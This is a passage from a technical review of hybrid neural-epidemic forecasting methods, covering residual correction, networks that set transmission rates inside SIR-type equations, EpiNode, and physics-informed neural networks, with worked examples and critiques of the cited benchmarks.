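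The test may also have given both hybrid designs an unfair advantage over the plain networks. Barman and colleagues held out the last 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of 2015 in turn. Each split needs its own SIR fit, but they report only one set of SIR parameters. If they estimated these parameters from the full record, the SIR curve contained information from the test months.

### Predicting the epidemic model's error

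Residual correction starts from the difference between the observed count y(t) and the modelled count m(t). A network learns to predict this difference, the residual r(t), and the forecaster adds the prediction to the compartmental forecast h weeks ahead:

```
r(t)     =  y(t) − m(t)
ŷ(t+h)   =  m(t+h) + r̂(t+h)
```

If the compartmental model forecasts 800 admissions and the network predicts a residual of 150, the final forecast is 950.

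The network should train on the errors of past forecasts, not on the residuals from fitting the model, because a model fits past data more closely than it predicts new data. In the straight-line example, the residuals from fitting eight weekly counts are typically about 0.17 log units, compared with 0.31 for the errors of a four-week forecast. A network trained on the fitting residuals would tend to make corrections that are too small, and it would have no examples of how the model's errors grow as it forecasts further ahead.

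An early system of this kind, DeepGLEAM (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021), trained a small recurrent network on the errors in GLEAM's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states, one to four weeks ahead. The network also used data on air travel between states, so that GLEAM's errors in one state could inform the correction in another. The data covered 16 weeks, from late May to mid-September 2020.

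The table shows the RMSE for each method. The averaged version of DeepGLEAM used a sampling method to draw 25 plausible sets of network weights, instead of choosing one, and averaged the resulting predictions to produce its forecast.

| Weeks ahead | GLEAM | DeepGLEAM | DeepGLEAM, averaged | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 66.0 | 58.3 | 239.9 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 57.7 | 46.6 | 213.3 |
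| 3 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 189.5 |
| 4 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 161.9 |

The standard correction reduced GLEAM's error by 10%, 12% and 5% at the first three horizons. Averaging made these reductions about twice as large or more. By the fourth week, neither version improved on GLEAM. The network alone had more than twice GLEAM's error at every horizon, so most of the hybrid's accuracy came from the epidemic model. The network's error shrank as the horizon grew, although forecasts normally get worse further ahead. This may be because the test covered so few weeks.

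Wu and colleagues got the best single-number forecasts by averaging, but they got better intervals by training the network directly on a quantile or interval score. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, reports a similar pattern across road traffic, epidemic and air-quality forecasts.

In *A semi-mechanistic modeling strategy for infectious diseases forecasting*, Hao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used quantile training to correct a SEIRD model of COVID-19 in 49 US state outbreaks, each lasting at least 100 days. They fitted the SEIRD model by least squares, with rates constant over time, and trained an LSTM to predict its errors in daily new cases. The LSTM's inputs were weather, travel, and the previous 12 days of cases and SEIRD errors.

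The LSTM predicted the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the SEIRD forecast's error. For a quantile q, the loss is q times the miss when the prediction is too low and 1 − q times the miss when it is too high. At q = 0.95, an underestimate adds 19 times as much to the loss as an overestimate of the same size. Training therefore raises the prediction to a level that the actual error should exceed only 5% of the time. Adding the three predictions to the SEIRD forecast gives a median and a 90% interval.

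In forecasts seven days ahead, the correction cut the SEIRD model's error by more than 50% on average. Error here is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the observed count. The average error on the day of the epidemic's peak fell from 40% to 10%.

However, an LSTM that forecast cases directly, without the SEIRD model, did about as well as the hybrid at horizons of up to roughly two weeks. The 50% cut therefore shows only that an LSTM with recent data beats a SEIRD model with constant rates, which is a weak baseline for an outbreak lasting months. Better evidence that the epidemic model helped the LSTM comes from horizons beyond two weeks, where the hybrid had clearly smaller errors than the LSTM alone.

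Hao and colleagues also made the task easier than real-time forecasting. They trained on 39 states and tested on the other 10, instead of training on earlier dates and testing on later ones. An LSTM could therefore learn how the pandemic developed in one state in a given month and use that to predict the same month in another. They also smoothed the counts with a seven-day moving average before fitting either model. Successive averages share six of their seven days, which makes the next day's value much easier to predict. The smoothing also left less daily noise for the SEIRD model to filter out.

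In the tuberculosis study by Barman and colleagues, residual correction helped weak networks most. The four networks' errors differed widely when they forecast alone, but were all between 5.00 and 5.51 when they corrected the SIR forecast. The transformer improved most, perhaps because subtracting the SIR curve removed differences between prefectures that it had failed to learn. N-HiTS, the best network on its own, got slightly worse at 12 months and about 5% worse at three months, but improved by about 10% at six months.

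### The noise left in the residual

Subtracting a smooth epidemic curve from noisy counts doesn't remove the noise. With the observed count again split into its expected value f and noise ε, the residual is:

```
r  =  y − m  =  (f − m) + ε
```

The part worth learning, f − m, is the compartmental model's own error. The better the model, the smaller this part becomes, while ε stays the same size. (Fitting the model to the same counts does move some of the noise into m, a quarter of it in the eight-week straight-line example. In new data, the residual keeps all of it.)

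Suppose expected weekly admissions vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1,000, and reporting noise has a standard deviation of 200. The table compares ways of estimating this week's expected admissions from one noisy count and a compartmental model. Suppose also that the model's error averages zero and is independent of the noise.

| Variance the model explains | Noise as a share of residual variance | Typical error, no correction | Typical error, full residual added | Typical error, residual scaled down |
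|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 1,000 | 200 | 196 |
| 90% | 29% | 316 | 200 | 169 |
| 98% | 67% | 141 | 200 | 115 |

Adding the full residual r to the compartmental model's output m always gives an error of 200, because m + r is the reported count. A network flexible enough to fit every residual therefore restores all the noise in that count, however good the compartmental model is. When the compartmental model explains 98% of the variance, adding the full residual gives a larger error than leaving the output uncorrected.

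The last column multiplies the residual by d²/(d² + σ²), where d is the typical size of the model's error and σ is the typical size of the noise. This is the best possible multiplier, and it falls from 0.96 in the top row to 0.71 and then 0.33. A better epidemic model still improves the final estimate, but only if the correction shrinks accordingly. The network has to learn how much to shrink the correction, using data in which noise makes up a larger share as the model improves.

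Forecasts need an even smaller correction, because the model's error will have changed by the target week. In the middle row, if the model's errors have a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, decaying to 0.41 over four weeks, the best multiplier falls from 0.71 to 0.29. At four weeks, the best correction reduces the typical error only from 316 to 297, while adding the full latest residual raises it to 398. DeepGLEAM lost its advantage by the fourth week, which is consistent with this pattern, but its test was too short to establish the cause.

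Residuals also include regular reporting effects, such as the weekend dip in daily cases. A network can learn these effects and forecast the reported counts more accurately, which may be what a health agency wants. But the correction then reflects the reporting system as well as the epidemic, so it may fail if reporting changes.

### Limiting the correction

A developer can limit the correction with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty strength κ increases, the predicted residual shrinks towards zero and the forecast approaches m, the compartmental forecast. For a correction with a single weight, trained on the sum of squared errors, the penalty multiplies the least-squares estimate by A/(A + κ), where A is the sum of the squared inputs. Setting κ = A halves the correction, and setting κ = 9A reduces it to a tenth.

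Shrinking the network's output towards zero brings the forecast back to the compartmental model's only if zero output means zero correction. Some software rescales the data so that the smallest training value becomes zero, and shrinking the output then pushes the correction towards the most negative past residual. Many programs also exempt the network's constant term from the penalty, so even a very strong penalty leaves a fixed adjustment, roughly equal to the compartmental model's average past error.

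Heavy weight decay can remove the epidemic model's influence from a series coupling, because it shrinks the weights on that model's outputs along with all the others. The forecast then moves towards zero or the average training count. In residual correction, the same penalty keeps the forecast close to the epidemic model's, including its errors. If the epidemic model forecasts a peak that never comes, a heavily regularized correction will leave most of the error in place.

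A simpler formula can also limit the correction. In the crystallization experiment described earlier, linear corrections extrapolated better than neural ones. That experiment was in chemistry, and its corrections multiplied the evaporation and heating terms inside the equations instead of adding to the final output. The table gives the losses Villumsen and colleagues reported, including for a version in which networks replaced both terms. They chose each network's size and weight decay without using the held-out run.

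| Model | Training loss | Loss on held-out runs (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equations only | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| With linear corrections | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| With neural corrections | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Networks in place of both terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |

The most flexible model had the lowest training loss but did much worse on new runs, while the linear corrections did almost equally well on training and new runs. The neural corrections still beat the uncorrected equations on average, and their average loss was fairly close to that of the linear corrections, given how few runs there were. The two corrections differed more clearly in consistency, with the neural corrections' losses varying about three times as much from run to run.

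Simplicity didn't guarantee good extrapolation, however. When Villumsen and colleagues replaced parts of the physical formulas with fitted polynomials, the held-out loss rose to 13.4, far worse than with no correction. They attribute this to small fitting errors that the surrounding nonlinear equations amplified outside the training range. The linear corrections probably worked because the physical model described most of the process and needed only small adjustments. An SIR model with a constant transmission rate may miss much more of a real epidemic, so a linear correction could be too simple.

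## Letting a network set the rates inside the equations

A constant transmission rate is often the least realistic part of a compartmental model. A developer can have a network supply a time-varying rate β(t), and sometimes other rates, to the otherwise unchanged equations. This reverses the series coupling, in which the network corrects the forecast afterwards. New infections still reduce the number of susceptible people, whatever β(t) the network produces.

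Nobody measures β(t), so the network has to infer it from case counts, and small errors in the counts can become large errors in β(t). A forecast also needs values of β(t) for future weeks, when there are no counts to infer them from.

### Training through the solver

Since the training data contain no correct values of β(t), training judges the network by the epidemic that its rates produce:

```
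repeat many times:
    the network outputs β(t) for every day of the training period
    a solver uses β(t) to step S, I and R forward from day to day
    the loss compares the modelled counts with the reported counts
    the chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the loss
    the algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss
```

The chain rule works here because a solver is a long series of simple calculations, much like the layers of a network. Developers call applying it this way backpropagating the error through the solver. Early in an epidemic, raising β by 0.01 per day for one day leaves about 1% more infectious people on every later day. If the modelled counts are too low in week 5, training can therefore raise β in any earlier week.

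*Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general method. In a universal differential equation, a universal approximator, such as a neural network, supplies all or part of the equation. The term covers neural ODEs as well as equations with delays, randomness or variation in space. Rackauckas and colleagues built software to train these models using adjoint methods, which calculate the effects of all the weights at once. Changing one weight at a time would require solving the equations thousands of times for each adjustment.

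An experiment with a predator-prey model illustrates how this approach can help when data are scarce. The model assumed a known birth rate for the prey and a constant death rate per head for the predators, and a network was trained to represent the interactions between the two species. A search for simple formulas then recovered the correct interaction terms from the trained network. The same kind of search failed to find the full equations from the same data.

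*Epi-DNNs* (Ning, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar design to Shanghai's Omicron outbreak of February to May 2022. Three networks, each with time as its only input, set the transmission, recovery and death rates of an SIR model with an added compartment for deaths. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) gives the network less freedom in an SIR test. The network sets only the transmission rate β(t) and the recovery rate γ stays constant, so slower recovery cannot account for a rise in infections.

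The equations keep the simulated epidemic plausible only if the network is put in the right place. Alsammani and Martcheva (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Universal Differential Equations for Epidemic Dynamics*, prove that adding a network's output directly to the rates of change can make a compartment negative. For example, if nobody is infectious and the network adds −5 people a day to dI/dt, the number of infectious people falls below zero. If it adds +5 instead, an outbreak starts without anyone to transmit the disease.

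Alsammani and Martcheva instead have the network set a non-negative rate per person, and multiply it by the size of the compartment that people are leaving. For new infections, they also require a factor that is zero when nobody is infectious. The usual term β(t)·S·I/N meets both conditions. *Managing spatio-temporal heterogeneity of susceptibles by embedding it into an homogeneous model* uses a network to set a rate r(t), and r(t)·I people a day move from an outside pool into the susceptible population of an outbreak's epicentre. This flow fails the first condition because it is not multiplied by the size of the pool, so the equation allows people to keep leaving after the pool is empty.

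### How noise in the counts reaches β(t)

Rearranging the SIR equation gives β(t) as N/S times the sum of γ and the growth rate of I, so noise in the estimated growth rate directly adds noise to β(t).

Suppose daily counts are proportional to I and carry independent noise of 10%. The estimated daily growth rate is the difference between the logarithms of two successive counts. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the standard deviation of their difference is about √2 × 0.1, or 0.14. Early in the epidemic, when S/N is close to 1, the estimated β has the same standard deviation, which is nearly half of a typical β of 0.3 per day. By the peak of an epidemic with an R0 of 3, S/N has fallen to a third and the error in β has tripled to 0.42.

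An unusually high count raises the growth estimate for one day and lowers it for the next, so the estimated β(t) zigzags. These errors largely cancel over the training period, where the modelled curve can pass close to every count, but not in a forecast that starts from the last estimate. An error of 0.14 per day, held for two weeks of exponential growth, makes the forecast too high or too low by a factor of about 7.

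The training method in Ning and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem. Their loss compares the observed change over each day with the change the solver predicts when started from that day's observed compartments. With a sufficiently flexible network, minimizing this loss gives nearly the same β(t) as calculating it from successive counts, although they do penalize the networks' weights. They also transform the time input into sine and cosine waves, because ordinary networks learn slow changes first and fast ones only later. This helps a network capture sudden changes in transmission, but probably also makes it easier to fit noise.

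Estimating the growth rate over a longer period reduces the noise but makes the estimate out of date. A straight line fitted to 14 daily log counts, for example, measures the growth rate at the middle of the period, 6.5 days before the last count. The table shows the effect on a two-week forecast that keeps the estimated growth rate constant. In the last column, β falls by 0.01 per day until the day of the forecast because people are avoiding contact, then stays constant. S/N stays close to 1.

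| Daily counts used | Standard deviation of growth rate, per day | Typical forecast error from noise | Forecast error from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.141 | factor of 7.2 | factor of 1.07 |
| 7 | 0.019 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.007 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 2.5 |
| 28 | 0.002 | factor of 1.03 | factor of 6.6 |

Of these four periods, seven days gives the smallest combined error. With noisier counts or a steadier β, a longer period would be better. The same tradeoff applies when a network sets β(t), but the network's size, training time and penalties determine the amount of smoothing, rather than a number of days.

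### Bounds, penalties and small networks

The simplest restriction is a range for β. Alsammani and Martcheva pass the network's raw output u through a scaled logistic function, G/(1 + e^(−u)), which keeps β between zero and a chosen maximum G. This prevents absurd rates but removes little ordinary noise. For example, if the true β is 0.3 and the allowed range is 0.1 to 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 takes the daily estimate outside the range on only about one day in six.

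A smoothness penalty acts on changes in β(t) instead of its level:

```
minimize  data error + λ · Σ [β(t+1) − β(t)]²
```

When λ is zero, β(t) can fit the noise, and as λ becomes very large, β(t) becomes constant and the model reduces to an ordinary SIR model. The penalty can trade the variance of a free β(t) against the bias of a fixed one. It also penalizes real jumps in β(t), such as the effect of a school closure, and tends to spread them over several days or weeks.

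Developers can also limit the size of the network. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) uses networks with at most 12 hidden units and no explicit penalty, on the grounds that a small network already limits the complexity of the function it can learn. In *Current state and open problems in universal differential equations for systems biology*, Philipps, Schmid and Hasenauer (2025) tested hybrid equations on realistic biological problems and found that noise and scarce data significantly degraded performance. They also found that regularization, which adds penalties of this general kind, could improve the models' accuracy and interpretability.

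### Choosing β(t) for the future

A network whose only input is time has no training data beyond the last count, so its output after that point depends largely on its design and may be unrelated to the disease. A network built from S-shaped functions eventually levels off, one built from functions with straight segments continues in a straight line, and one that uses sine and cosine inputs produces more waves.

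Most forecasters therefore choose a rule for extending β beyond the data. A smoothness penalty can supply one. With no data to fit, a penalty on changes in β is smallest when β stays at its last value, while a penalty on changes in slope would continue the latest trend. *Nowcasting and forecasting COVID-19 waves* (Albani, Albani et al., 2022) compared several ways to extend β(t) in a SEIR-type model fitted with this kind of penalty. Using data from New York City, Chicago, the state of São Paulo and British Columbia, it found that all of the rules gave accurate forecasts for 15 days. The choice matters more over a whole season, because a constant β can produce a peak only by depleting the susceptible population, and a β that keeps rising or falling in a straight line eventually leaves any plausible range.

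A network can learn how β depends on a variable other than time. For influenza, weather is a natural choice. A network that receives only smoothed temperatures cannot easily fit the noise in a particular week's count, because nothing in its input identifies that week.

### Learning β from Italian weather

Ziarelli, Pagani and colleagues (2025), in *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate*, used this idea to forecast influenza in Italy. Their network outputs the rate of change of β:

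```
dβ/dt = network(β, temperature, humidity, δ)
```

A solver integrates this equation to get β(t), which enters a SEIR model. The number δ is constant within a season but differs between seasons. It represents whatever the weather does not explain, such as the circulating strains and existing immunity.

The researchers trained the network on nine of the ten seasons from 2010–11 to 2019–20 and tested it on the remaining one. For the test season, they froze the network and used the first 49 days of data to estimate only δ and the starting value of β, penalizing estimates far from the values in the training seasons. This approach suits a short record because the network learns from nine complete epidemics, leaving only two numbers to estimate from the early counts of the new one.

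Before using real data, Ziarelli and colleagues trained the method on 50 simulated epidemics in which temperature controlled transmission. In one of these epidemics, the estimated β(t) was off by about 1.3% on average, despite 10% noise in the weekly counts. In the earlier example, the comparable error from using successive daily counts was nearly 50%. The network did so well partly because all 50 epidemics followed the same smooth law and the noise was independent from week to week. A network with two layers of four units, which has about 40 weights when given three inputs, had the lowest median test error, and larger networks did worse.

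The results on real influenza were mixed. Ziarelli and colleagues show three test seasons, each with the median forecast of 20 networks that started from different random weights:

| Test season | Result |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Forecast followed the observed wave well |
| 2017–18 | Correct peak week, but the peak was too low |
| 2018–19 | Correct peak height, but almost three weeks early |

The 2017–18 peak was higher than any in the training seasons. For 2018–19, extending the observation period from 49 to 98 days brought the forecast closer to the data, but an average wave lasts 28 weeks, so 98 days is half of it.

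Estimates of β(t) were least reliable after the peak. In the Italian data, the estimated β kept rising while the epidemic was dying out. With so few infectious people left, even a large error in β has little effect on the number of new cases, so the loss barely penalizes it. The error does little harm in a forecast that ends with the season, but in a longer forecast an inflated β could produce a false second wave.

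The study also leaves the contribution of the weather uncertain. Temperatures follow much the same course every winter, as Ziarelli and colleagues point out, so the network may be using temperature mainly to tell the time of year. They do not report a comparison with a network given the date instead, which would help to show whether temperature adds anything more. They also used recorded weather for the test seasons, whereas a real forecaster would need weather forecasts or seasonal averages. Because they held out one season at a time, the network could be trained on later seasons than the one it forecast.

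Surveillance noise could affect δ too. The researchers assumed that the reporting system detected 23% of infections in every season, although the estimates they cite range from 18% to 29%. If the true share in the test season was not 23%, δ and the starting value of β would have to compensate.

### EpiNode: extrapolating the parts of the infection series

Weather records are not always available, and weather matters little for many diseases. EpiNode, the forecaster that Su and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses only the infection series.

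Su and colleagues turned to this design after simpler hybrids had failed. One hybrid, which used the undivided infection series to drive its equations, reproduced simulated SIRS epidemics with constant rates but missed the pattern of yearly winter waves in real data on influenza-like illness. The team attributes this failure to seasonality and waning immunity, which cause the waves but which the model had to infer from infection counts alone.

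EpiNode gets the trend, seasonal cycle and residual described earlier through variational mode decomposition, which splits a series into several curves that add up to the original, each made up of a narrow band of frequencies. The slowest third of the curves form the trend, the next third form the seasonal part, and the rest form the residual. For future dates, EpiNode repeats the last seasonal cycle, holds the residual constant and continues the trend along a line fitted to its most recent values. It takes the length of a cycle from the data, with 52 weeks as the fallback for weekly series. The decomposition uses only counts from before the forecast date.

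Each part drives its own neural ODE, which summarizes that part's history in a set of numbers. EpiNode can also supply a few earlier values of the part alongside the current one. Another network combines the three summaries and outputs the transmission, recovery and immunity-loss rates, all confined to ranges chosen for the disease. A solver then uses these rates in the SIRS equations to calculate infections. Su and colleagues train all the networks together by backpropagating the error in the infection curve, with extra weight on the most recent observations.

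After each solver step, EpiNode rescales the compartments to add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the new values (0.9) and the previous ones (0.1). The SIRS equations already keep the total at 1, so the main effect is to shorten each step by a tenth, which is roughly the same as lowering all three rates by 10%. The infection curve still behaves like an SIRS epidemic, but the estimated rates need adjusting before they are used for another purpose.

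The extrapolation rules probably matter a lot. During training, the three parts add up to the observed infections, so the networks can adjust the rates in response to recent counts. In a forecast, the networks receive only the extended line, the repeated cycle and the constant. These inputs stay the same even if the next wave arrives early or is unusually large.

### EpiNode's benchmark

The real-data test used weekly records of influenza-like illness from July 2022 to July 2025. EpiNode trained on the first 70% of the series, which included two winters, and forecast the remaining 30%, a much longer horizon than operational forecasts use. The table compares EpiNode with three other models. Two of them have no epidemic equations. KAN-ODEs are neural ODEs whose networks learn the shape of their activation functions, and ARIMA is a standard statistical model that forecasts from past values and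 past errors. The third, EINN-SIRS, is a version of the EINN forecaster introduced earlier, with the SIRS equations in its training loss.

| Model | RMSE | Error in peak week | Peak underestimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.0093 | 0 weeks | 0.018 |
| KAN-ODEs | 0.0209 | 28 weeks | 0.055 |
| ARIMA | 0.0216 | 28 weeks | 0.057 |
| EINN-SIRS | 0.0302 | 14 weeks | 0.063 |

EpiNode's RMSE was less than half that of KAN-ODEs, and it was the only one of the four models to predict the timing of the peak correctly. KAN-ODEs, ARIMA and three other models all missed the peak by exactly 28 weeks. Their highest values were probably at one end of the forecast period, which would mean they forecast no winter wave. KAN-ODEs and ARIMA still had a lower RMSE than EINN-SIRS, because influenza is low for most of the year, when a flat forecast is nearly right.

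EINN-SIRS did much better on simulated SIRS epidemics with periodically varying rates, where its RMSE was 0.0247, compared with 0.1310 for an LSTM. It also estimated the height of the main peak more accurately than EpiNode, with an error of 0.027 against 0.054. The simulated data came from the same equations that EINN-SIRS uses in its loss. Influenza-like illness is a less natural fit for SIRS. Su and colleagues treat the surveillance series as the infectious share of the population and assume that everyone else is susceptible at the start, although many people have some immunity from earlier seasons.

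Several features of the benchmark favour EpiNode. Su and colleagues tuned EpiNode's decomposition and delay settings on each dataset but ran the competing models with default settings. The main result on real data comes from a single US region. In other regions, particularly federal health regions 7 and 10, the peaks were less regular and EpiNode underestimated the surge. The benchmark also omits a forecast that repeats the previous winter, even though EpiNode's seasonal input does much the same thing. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the networks and epidemic equations add to a repeated seasonal cycle.

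EpiNode produces a single infection curve with no interval around it, so the WIS and coverage cannot assess its uncertainty. The reported spread between training runs shows only how much the result depends on random starting weights. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations* that such models' usefulness depends on rigorous estimates of uncertainty in both their parameters and predictions. For EpiNode, an obvious first step would be to estimate uncertainty about the future trend and seasonal cycle.

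### Decomposition or equations?

Su and colleagues ran ablations, tests that remove or replace one component of a system at a time. On four of the five datasets, splitting the series into three parts gave a lower RMSE than two, and two gave a lower RMSE than one. On the fifth, simulated SIRS data with varying rates, two parts were best. Three separate neural ODEs consistently did better than one that received all three parts, and adding earlier values of each part usually helped. Variational mode decomposition was the best splitting method on the same four datasets, and a wavelet method was best on the fifth.

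These tests show that decomposition contributes to EpiNode's accuracy, but none of them removes the SIRS equations, so the equations' contribution is unknown. Measuring it would require a version that keeps the decomposition and the three neural ODEs but has an ordinary network output the infections directly.

Comparisons with the other models offer only indirect evidence. EINN-SIRS, which has the epidemic equations but no decomposition, did poorly on real influenza data. EpiNode also beat TimeKAN and TimeMixer++, which separate fast and slow patterns but have no epidemic equations. Perhaps the combination matters, with the decomposition supplying the timing of the next wave and the equations keeping its shape plausible. But these models differ from EpiNode in many other ways, including how much tuning they received. The poor result for EINN-SIRS also doesn't show that the SIRS equations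 are useless for influenza, because EINN-SIRS only penalizes departures from them during training, while EpiNode solves them at every step.

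## Adding the epidemic equations to the training loss

A physics-informed neural network (PINN), such as EINN-SIRS, includes the epidemic equations only as a penalty in its training loss. It needs no solver for the equations, and its predictions can depart from them to fit the observed counts better. This could help when the equations are only roughly right, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give errors in fitting the counts and how much to give violations of the equations.

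### The residual

For the SIR model, with S and I measured as shares of the population, the loss is:

```
loss  =  mean of (I − observed I)²     over the observation times
       + λ · mean of (r_S² + r_I²)     over the collocation points

r_S  =  dS/dt + β S I
r_I  =  dI/dt − β S I + γ I
```

The residuals r_S and r_I measure how far the network's curves are from obeying each equation. Suppose the network outputs S = 0.9 and I = 0.02 at one collocation point, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 per day. New infections are then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.009 per day and recoveries are 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 per day, so the equation gives dI/dt = 0.004 per day. If the network's curve for I has a slope of 0.008 per day, twice that rate, the residual r_I is 0.008 − 0.004 = 0.004 per day.

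Training can shrink this residual by flattening the curve. If β is also adjustable, training can instead make the residual zero by raising β to 0.72, without changing the curve. A PINN with a freely varying β(t) can therefore fit noise and still satisfy the equations.

Software computes the slope by automatic differentiation. A network is a chain of simple functions with known derivatives, so the software can apply the chain rule from the input t through to the output. For a network with a single hidden unit, I(t) = a·tanh(wt + b), the slope is a·w·(1 − tanh²(wt + b)). The computed slope is exact at any moment, including moments between weekly counts. The software then applies the chain rule a second time to compute how each weight affects the loss.

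Developers often add further penalties. In *Constraint-Aware Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Zinihi and Ehrhardt (2026) penalize negative compartment sizes and populations above the maximum that births and deaths can sustain. They also redraw the collocation points in every round of training and place more of them where the residual is large.

### Choosing the weight

A small example shows how λ settles a disagreement. Suppose that the infectious share is 0.02 on one day and the next day's count puts it at 0.028. The network draws a straight line with slope s from the first value. Its data error is (s − 0.008)², and its equation error at the first day, with the rates above, is (s − 0.004)². The slope with the lowest total loss is:

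```
s = (0.008 + 0.004 λ) / (1 + λ)
```

With λ = 0.1 the slope is 0.0076, close to the data. With λ = 1 it is 0.006, and with λ = 10 it is 0.0044, close to the equation.

The best weight λ depends on how reliable the count is compared with the equation. If the count has a typical error of σ and the real epidemic departs from the equation by a typical amount τ, the best λ in this example is σ²/τ². When σ and τ are both 0.004, the best λ is 1. If τ is only 0.001, it rises to 16.

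Experiments outside epidemiology fit this rule. *Physics-Informed Deep B-Spline Networks* (2025) found that more weight on the data reduced the error when the data were clean, and more weight on the equations reduced it when the data were noisy. In *Physics-Informed Field Inversion for Sparse Data Assimilation* (2025), a larger equation weight kept a model from overfitting noisy observations and brought its predictions very close to the noise-free curve. The equations were appropriate in these tests, but in an epidemic τ is unknown.

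The appropriate λ also depends on the units. Measuring time in weeks instead of days makes each residual seven times larger and its square 49 times larger, so λ must be divided by 49 to keep the same balance. The equation weight used in one study is therefore little help in choosing the weight for another.

A large weight on the equations can also make training harder. A curve with no infections satisfies the SIR equations, so the network can drift towards a flat line before it has learned the shape of the data. *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that too much emphasis on the equations early in training can hinder the fit to the data, and that runs with a large equation weight needed about 4,000 extra rounds before the estimated quantity began to settle. Zinihi and Ehrhardt avoid this by fitting the data first and adding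 the equations in a second stage.

In *PINN Training using Biobjective Optimization*, Heldmann, Berkhahn and colleagues (2023) used German COVID-19 data to measure the effect of the weight. Their compartmental model adds vaccinated and hospitalized people to SIR. They trained the network on roughly 16 weeks of data, from October 2021 to the end of January 2022, and forecast the next four weeks, which included the first peak of the Omicron wave. Their loss gives the data a weight of α and the equations a weight of 1 − α, which is equivalent to λ = (1 − α)/α.

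| α | Equivalent λ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (data only) | 0 | 0.0961 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0553 |
| 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0031 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0104 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0853 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1030 |

When trained only on data, the network fitted the training weeks almost perfectly but missed the decline that followed. The forecast was just as bad when the equations had too much weight. Heldmann and colleagues explain that in this case the network had learned the rates of the Delta wave, which did not suit Omicron. The useful range was narrow, as raising α from 0.995 to 0.996 quadrupled the error.

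A forecaster in January 2022 could not have found that range this way. The error in the table covers the four forecast weeks as well as the training weeks, so choosing α = 0.995 requires data from the weeks being forecast. Heldmann and colleagues also used later data to set the transmission rate in the equations. They chose it so that the compartmental model reproduced the height of the Omicron peak, which came in mid-February, after the training data ended.

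They also propose a way to choose α from the training losses alone. The developer trains the network with several values of α and plots each run's data error against its equation error. The best runs form a curve, the Pareto front, along which neither error can fall without the other rising. The developer then looks for a sharp bend in the curve, where both errors are close to their minimum. Thirteen training runs, which took 39 minutes, were enough to draw the curve. The value of α at the bend is a good compromise on past data, but it may not give the best forecasts.

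Even a well-chosen weight doesn't rule out overfitting. In *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that uses extra networks to supply the unknown rates in the equations. They used simulated data about spreading populations. At the highest noise level, the error on held-out data rose late in training, a sign of overfitting, even though the loss included the equations. A network with four layers of 32 units was more robust to noise than one with six layers of 128.

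Crossley and colleagues also found that when the equation weight was very small, the network's curve matched the observations closely but the rates it had learned were wrong. They detected this by putting the learned rates into an ordinary solver, whose output was much less accurate than the network's own curve. An epidemic forecaster can check a learned β(t) the same way. If the solver's curve differs from the network's, the network's curve does not satisfy the epidemic equations.

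### Collocation points after the last observation

A network's output can satisfy the equations throughout the training period but violate them immediately afterwards. In the example above, with S = 0.9, I = 0.02 and constant rates, the equations require I to rise by 0.004 per day on the last day of data. If the network's curve matches that slope exactly but then continues as a straight line, 13% of the population will be infectious four weeks later and the number will still be rising. Under the SIR equations, the infectious share peaks at about 12.6% after roughly 16 days and falls to about 5% by the end of the fourth week.

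Placing collocation points in the forecast period penalizes a straight-line forecast. Because the network has no counts to fit in that period, it can bring the equations' residual close to zero, and its curve approaches the one a solver would produce from the same starting point. The forecast then depends on the network's estimate of S and I on the last day of data and on the rates assumed for the future.

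If a network also outputs β(t) for those future days, the extra collocation points constrain the forecast much less, because a suitable β(t) could make even the straight line satisfy the equations for a few weeks. The developer therefore has to restrict β in the forecast period, for example by holding it constant.

In forecasts for 21 Italian regions, Nguyen and colleagues compared constant rates with rates that change once. Both versions used collocation points throughout the forecast period. Initial estimates of the rates came from an ordinary SIR fit to the 35 training days, and small networks then adjusted them within set limits. The single-phase PINN used one β and one γ for the whole wave. The multi-phase version, MP-PINN, switched to a second pair 30 days after the last observation to represent changes in policy and behaviour.

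The table gives the average symmetric percentage error, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | First 30 days | After 30 days | All 97 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Network without equations | 0.35 | 1.57 | 1.19 |
| Single-phase PINN | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| MP-PINN | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Both PINNs had about 40% less error than the SIR model in the first month. After that, the single-phase PINN was worse than the SIR model, while the two-phase PINN was still better.

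But the second phase contained no data, so the counts could not determine its rates. Nguyen and colleagues set the limits from expert judgement. They let β range from almost zero to twice its initial estimate, and the recovery rate γ from one to three times its initial estimate, so the middle of the range for γ was double that estimate. Almost any pair of rates within these limits could satisfy the equations, because the network's curve could adapt to them. The long-range forecast therefore probably reflects the chosen limits more than anything the network learned.

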